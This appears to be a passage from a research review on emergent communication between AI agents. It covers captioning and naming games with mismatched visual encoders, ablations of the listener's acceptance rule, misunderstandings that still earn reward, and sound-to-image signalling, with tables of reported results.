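Ochiai and colleagues also cite retrieval results as evidence of a lean towards A's vision. Under strong mismatch, B identified A's captions 47.7 per cent of the time (± 13.8), while A identified B's 70.3 per cent of the time (± 3.7). Under moderate mismatch, the two rates were almost equal, at 87.6 and 87.5 per cent. This asymmetry is weaker evidence because B was poor at identifying captions in general, and identified even its own only 53.4 per cent of the time. The asymmetry also disappears in text-to-image retrieval,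 where A scored 33.2 per cent with B's captions and B scored about 38 per cent with A's.

It isn't clear why the captions favour A. DINOv2's way of grouping photographs may be easier to put into five tokens. But A had the same encoder in every pairing and spoke first in every round, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the encoder from the effect of speaking first. Swapping the agents' places would be an easy check. Ochiai and colleagues warn that if people deployed systems like these, one encoder's biases could become part of a common language without anyone noticing.

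### Agreement without content

Ochiai and colleagues tested what the acceptance rule contributes by replacing it with simpler rules in the moderately mismatched pair. In the next table, agreement is the correlation between the distances among A's captions and those among B's. Visual information is the share of the variation in the other agent's visual features that captions predict, minus the share that shuffled captions predict.

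| The listener accepts | Agreement | Visual information | Text-to-image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the Metropolis–Hastings rule | 0.872 | 0.286 | 62.0% |
| by a score from its own image–text matcher | 0.718 | 0.099 | 38.3% |
| everything | 0.774 | 0.037 | 15.8% |
| at random, at the usual rate | 0.011 | 0.009 | 10.0% |
| nothing | 0.042 | 0.039 | 9.8% |

When the listener accepted everything, agreement stayed high, but the agents ended up with about 3.5 different captions, compared with 90.8 under the normal rule. A choice among 3.5 captions carries at most 1.8 bits of information, while a choice among 90.8 can carry up to 6.5. In one further run, which the averages leave out, the accept-everything agents repeated a single token five times for every photograph, so they agreed completely but their captions carried no information about the photographs.

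Copying probably leads to this collapse because nothing stops common captions from spreading. A caption that is slightly more common gets copied more often, which makes it even more common, and it spreads to photographs it doesn't suit. A listener that checks each proposal against its own view will usually reject a caption that fits badly. Random rejection doesn't help, as the fourth row shows, so the rejections have to depend on what the listener sees.

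The earlier naming game had a milder form of the same problem. When Taniguchi and colleagues had agents name handwritten digits, agents that copied every name reached an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But they sorted the digits no better than agents that never communicated, and they sorted photographs of fruit worse. The normal rule also produced more agreement on the digits, with a score of 0.91. In 2026, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa compared the two rules using two cameras looking at ten scanned objects. Over ten seeds, the normal rule again beat copying, both at recovering the object categories and at making the agents use the same words. They tested this only on views from training.

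High agreement between two agents' messages is therefore poor evidence of shared meaning unless the messages vary with what the agents perceive. A researcher should at least count the distinct messages and check whether one agent's messages predict anything about the other's representations.

### Success without agreement

Kondylidis and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which agents succeed although they interpret signals differently. They argue that research on emergent languages has generally treated successful coordination as a sign of shared interpretation. In their red-and-green game, the receiver almost always interpreted signals as the sender would have in about 40 per cent of 1,000 pairs, and almost never did in another 40 per cent.

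These misunderstandings can give an agent false beliefs about the world. Suppose the right response is to open the switch for red and close it for green. An agent sends X when it sees red, but would itself close the switch on hearing X. Its partner opens the switch, unseen by the sender, and both receive the reward. If the sender assumes its partner interprets X the same way, it will conclude that closing the switch is the right response to red.

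Three agents that all play one another can succeed only if they share a single code, so Kondylidis and colleagues propose using such a group to detect misunderstandings. Any outsider that succeeds with one of the three in both roles must also use their code. This kind of misunderstanding is less likely in the captioning game, because a listener that accepts a caption also learns to write it.

### Hearing and seeing

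In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) paired a sender that hears with a receiver that sees, a larger difference than using different encoders on the same photographs. The sender might get the sound of a barking dog, and the receiver has to pick the picture of a dog from several candidates. They exchange binary messages until the receiver is ready to choose. The agents train on a common reward, unlike those of Ochiai and colleagues.

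| Bits per message | Sound to sound | Sound to image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 34% |
| 5 | 87% | 70% |
| 10 | 82% | 81% |
| 30 | 83% | 83% |
| 50 | 87% | 85% |

Pitzer and Mihai conclude that agents with different senses need longer messages. Most of their evidence is the 17-point gap at five bits. The other gaps are no larger than the unexplained drop from 87 to 82 per cent in the sound-to-sound column. But the receiver that saw images was less certain of its choices at every message length, which also supports their conclusion.

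The hearing agent's messages worked for a receiver that could only see, but they still carried details of the sound. In tests with synthetic sounds, its messages for a single class varied with pitch, though the pattern was weaker than in the pair that shared a sense. When Pitzer and Mihai flipped bits that varied within a class, accuracy fell less for the seeing receiver, perhaps because those bits carried details of the sound that it couldn't use.

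Agents that shared a sense, however, did not necessarily share a code. Pitzer and Mihai took the sender that had trained with a seeing receiver and paired it with a hearing receiver from another system. Although both heard the same kind of sound, they scored 9.2 per cent, no better than guessing. Two epochs (passes through the training data) raised this to 53.3 per cent, and 100 epochs raised it to 84.2 per cent. Over those 100 epochs, the sender's accuracy with its original partner fell from 82.5 to 71.2 per cent. After 15 epochs it scored 75.4 and 77.7 per cent with the two partners, so one sender could communicate reasonably well with both, though less accurately with its original partner than before.

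### Would common symbols change what agents see?

Ochiai and colleagues froze their agents' visual encoders, so the agents' visual representations could not change. The experiment shows that agents can share some symbols while keeping their own representations, but not whether they would still keep them if their encoders could change. The researchers name this as an open question.

In theory, agents' representations and their shared language should influence each other. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) argues that internal representations formed alongside a shared language constrain, from the top down, how an agent interprets its senses. In the joint model, this constraint is the term p(z | w), which makes some representations z of an object more probable than others once the agent has settled on a name w.

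The 2022 naming game included a test of this kind, since its visual networks kept training. It compared a version in which each agent's categories guided the training of its visual network with one in which they didn't. The table shows how well the two agents' categories matched the true ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Pictures | Communication | Categories don't guide vision | Categories guide vision |
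|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | naming game | 0.71 and 0.72 | 0.78 and 0.78 |
| Digits | none | 0.60 and 0.64 | 0.65 and 0.68 |
| Fruit | naming game | 0.65 and 0.65 | 0.76 and 0.77 |
| Fruit | none | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.64 and 0.65 |

Letting categories guide vision helped in every case, and in plots of the representations, pictures of the same digit moved closer together. But agents with purely private categories gained nearly as much as those that shared names, so most of the benefit seems to come from having categories rather than from sharing them. The results don't show whether the two agents' representations became more alike, and both agents had the same network design.

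The harder case would be the pair in which B's captions came to follow A's vision. If B's encoder could learn from those captions, B might start to group photographs as A does and lose distinctions it used to make. This assimilation could happen without anyone rewarding it. Researchers could test for it by unfreezing B's encoder and measuring the similarity between the two encoders before and after the game. They would also need a control in which B trains for just as long on captions of its own, because further training alone could bring the encoders closer.
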